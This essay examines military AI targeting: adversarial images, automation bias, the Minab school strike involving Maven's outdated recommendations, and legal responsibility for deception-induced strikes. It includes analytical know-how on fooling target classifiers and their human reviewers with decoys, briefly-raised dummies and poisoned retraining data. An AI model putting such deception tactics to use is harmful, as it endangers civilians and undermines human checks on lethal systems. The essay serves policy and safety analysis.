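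In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether image alterations that fool machines also fool people. They altered photographs to fool several image classifiers at once, changing each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255. Participants saw each photograph for roughly 60 to 70 milliseconds, then chose between two answers, such as cat or dog. Participants made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than on photographs with the same alteration added upside down, so noise alone does not explain the effect.

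Haste does not fully explain the effect. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that much fainter alterations slightly biased people's choices even when they had longer to look. Analysts of drone video get far more than 70 milliseconds, and an enemy can rarely alter every pixel they see, so these experiments provide little evidence of how often an analyst would fall for a patch or a decoy. But they are evidence against the assumption that a trick designed for a machine will have no effect on the person checking the machine's output.

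Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it, is probably a bigger problem. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed volunteers a rapid series of pictures labelled as enemies or civilians. The volunteers then saw one of the pictures again without its label, said whether it showed enemies or civilians, and heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, people changed their answer about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

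The volunteers were not soldiers, and they had only a glimpse of the image and their memory of it. An analyst who can enlarge the image or call up another has better reasons to keep their original judgement. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with help from an AI or a human adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that training can help if it goes beyond the basics.

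Deferring to a machine is often reasonable, which makes the habit hard to break. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the US Naval Institute's magazine, Jatho and Kroll (2022) imagine a targeting system that is 98% accurate in tests and a trained operator who is 88% accurate, and ask whether the operator would question the system under fire. If both have to judge whether an object is real or a decoy, and their errors are independent, the machine is right in 87% of the cases where they disagree. An operator who has worked with it for months will therefore learn to defer to it.

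Now the enemy introduces a decoy that fools the machine three times in four but has no effect on the operator. When the two disagree about one of these decoys, the operator is right about 96% of the time. The operator should no longer defer to the machine, but nothing on the screen shows this. The operator would have to notice an unusual run of disagreements, which takes time and some confidence in their own judgement.

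That confidence tends to fade. Jatho and Kroll point out that operators who stop doing a task themselves lose the skill they need to catch the machine's mistakes. They add that extra sensors can make this worse, because a person who can't take in all the data the machine used will feel less entitled to disagree with it. The case for combining sensors is still good, but a weaker human check may offset some of the gain.

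People can also misunderstand a machine that is working as designed. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Jatho and Kroll describe how the ship's Aegis combat system had reassigned the airliner's tracking number to a fighter jet far away. When someone asked what the contact with the old number was doing, the operator correctly answered that it was a descending fighter. That answer contributed to the decision to fire on the airliner, although nobody had deceived the crew.

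Tests of the software alone would miss failures like this. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that we can learn little from current evaluations of AI models about how people use them in hurried, hierarchical settings. Jatho and Kroll likewise want armed forces to test operator and machine together. They think a well-designed team can do much better than either alone, and don't conclude that people should be taken out of the process. A person is most useful when they have information the machine lacks, for example that the trucks in the image belong to a unit that surrendered yesterday, and adds much less by studying the same picture for two minutes.

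### The 2026 hearing and the Minab school strike

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives heard evidence on military AI on 16 September 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and the University of Massachusetts.

Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026) summarises Oliverio's report of experts' doubts about human approval. AI shortens the time between finding a target and striking it, which makes it hard to establish whether the operator actually distinguished a legitimate target from an illegitimate one. Experts are increasingly concerned about whether the operator has the time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. These are opinions about human review in general, and they include no measurements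 of how often hurried reviewers miss a deception.

The hearing record also includes a New York Times article about a drone, guided entirely by AI, that killed three Ukrainians. Nobody reviews such a weapon's target in the final seconds, and any outside check has to happen before launch.

The commission met about six months after a strike that had made review time a public issue. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. According to EconoTimes, a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 170. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

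Reporting on the Pentagon's internal inquiry into the strike on an Iranian primary school points to outdated records. US databases still listed the site as a military facility, which it had once been. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of US reporting, says that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

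Maven then put the site on the list of recommended targets, Bloomberg's sources said, and some staff at US Central Command trusted those recommendations too much. Some had expected Maven to flag outdated information. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the system, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike.

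How much blame AI deserves is still in dispute. Semafor's early account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, said the first speculation about AI was wrong. Bloomberg's later reporting gives Maven a larger role but also describes people making the decision. The accounts are compatible if the software repeated an old error and people passed it on. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

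No published account indicates that deception played any part in the strike. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that schools in Iran were being used to launch attacks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the accounts of the inquiry describe outdated records and don't mention Iran disguising the school or planting false information about it. Minab is therefore evidence only about human review.

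This is fairly troubling evidence about how well review works. Anyone with a recent commercial image could see the walls and the football pitch, and review missed the error even though nobody was hiding it. A deceiver would have tried to remove such clues, so the same process would probably miss many deliberately hidden errors.

The shortage of time was also partly a choice. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Checking each one for half an hour would take 500 working hours, or ten hours for 50 analysts. Strikes on most buildings could have waited for those checks, since the buildings would still have been there the next day.

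More time alone might not have saved the school, however, because a reviewer who spent half an hour rereading the same database would have found the same wrong entry. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the related point that the danger comes partly from building fast systems on incomplete or outdated records. The reviewers needed the 2019 note, a new image, and enough time to look at both.

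### What speed can do for the defender

Commanders have good reasons for wanting speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, says in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI lets leaders decide faster than the enemy can react, while people still make the final decisions on what to shoot. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that this advantage is real but calls for more oversight. It is doubtful that faster targeting has also become more careful. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

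Speed can also help defenders catch deception if they use it to check alerts. In the earlier example, a reviewer would need more than four hours to check 125 alerts. Suppose a second drone automatically views each flagged object from another side and settles nine alerts in ten. The reviewer could check the remaining 12 or 13 in about 25 minutes and meet the half-hour deadline, provided the drone's checks are reliable. However, a deceiver who knows about these checks will make dummies that look real from every side.

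Faster updates would shorten the repair stage. If engineers could turn a captured decoy into a tested patch overnight, the enemy would have to keep inventing new decoys. But rapid retraining leaves less time to test the patch and makes it easier for the enemy to poison the training data with misleading decoys.

A machine can also wait where a person might not dare to. Let p be the probability that a contact is a real threat, W the cost of firing at something harmless, and H the cost of holding fire against a real threat. Firing has the lower expected cost when

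p > W/(W + H).

If W is 10 and a tank crew's lives are at stake, so H is 90, firing makes sense at any probability above 10%. If a robot is at risk instead, H falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 67%. A decoy that looks 40% likely to be real would draw fire from the crew but not from the robot. This benefit depends on the robot being able to wait. A small attack drone with a few minutes of battery left will be lost whether it attacks or not, so its operator has less reason to hold back.

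Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted in Air Force Times, says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of all targets because they are still camouflaged. Holding fire doesn't help with the ones it misses, since the machine never identifies them as targets.

Delay does the most harm in missile defence. A ballistic missile 60 kilometres away and travelling at 1.5 kilometres per second arrives in 40 seconds. If an interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it, only 15 seconds remain for the decision, which rules out a two-minute review. The harm from holding fire is also very large, so under the formula it is better to shoot at anything that might be real. The fifth step of the argument is therefore right about missile defence, and good decoys will use up interceptors.

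Some air defence allows more time. A propeller-driven drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour takes 20 minutes to cover the same distance, which is enough for several reviews or a check with an interceptor's camera.

Planned strikes on buildings are at the other extreme. Waiting a day usually does little harm, so the fifth step fails unless commanders impose the deadline themselves. *Hands on the Trigger* warns that autonomy is moving from bounded uses into ground operations and cities. Fighting there exposes civilians more than fighting in the open sky does, and saving time often matters less.

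Mobile targets fall in between, and the deceiver has some control over how long the other side has to decide. An enemy who raises a dummy missile launcher for ten minutes and then covers it again makes the chance to strike seem brief, so the other side has to fire quickly or let it go. The dummy also needs to withstand only ten minutes of inspection, so it can be cheaper than one that stands in a field all day.

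### Who answers for a strike that deception caused

The laws of war permit most deception. Armies may use decoys, camouflage and false radio traffic, though they may not, for example, pose as civilians or medics to kill. Even when the enemy uses deception, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. What is feasible depends on the time available, and far less can be verified in the 15 seconds before an interceptor has to launch than in the weeks before a planned campaign. A commander who chooses to spend only two minutes on a target that could have waited therefore has a weak excuse for being fooled.

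It is less clear whether the deceiver is also responsible. In *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Corn, a former US Army lawyer, considers machines that generate false signals to mislead an enemy's sensors. Corn thinks the answer may depend on how much control the deceiver has over the weapon. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a guide written by legal experts, someone who "wrests control of a weapon system" becomes responsible for its use, to the degree and for as long as they control it. For example, hackers who take over a missile and steer it into a hospital would be responsible for the hospital's destruction.

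A decoy doesn't give its owner that kind of control, because the enemy still decides whether to fire and with what. Corn finds it much harder to argue that corrupting someone's decision amounts to controlling their weapon. Corn also considers that argument dangerous, because it could relieve the side that fires of its duty to take precautions.

Decoys near civilians are the difficult case. On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. A modern army might create a false radar signature beside a village. The Oslo Manual recognises that the deceiver may have some responsibility if harm to civilians is foreseeable, at least under the general duty to take precautions. Corn describes the law here as ill-defined and heavily dependent on the facts.

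Criminal guilt is narrower still because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An operator who honestly mistook a bus for a missile launcher would usually not be guilty of a war crime, even if the operator's state had broken its obligations. When a classifier, a hurried reviewer and an outdated database together cause the error, there may be nobody who had the required intent or knowledge.

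A Senate committee has adopted a defense bill amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that is intended to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The House committee's version of the bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive could then cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets but leaves the firing to people.
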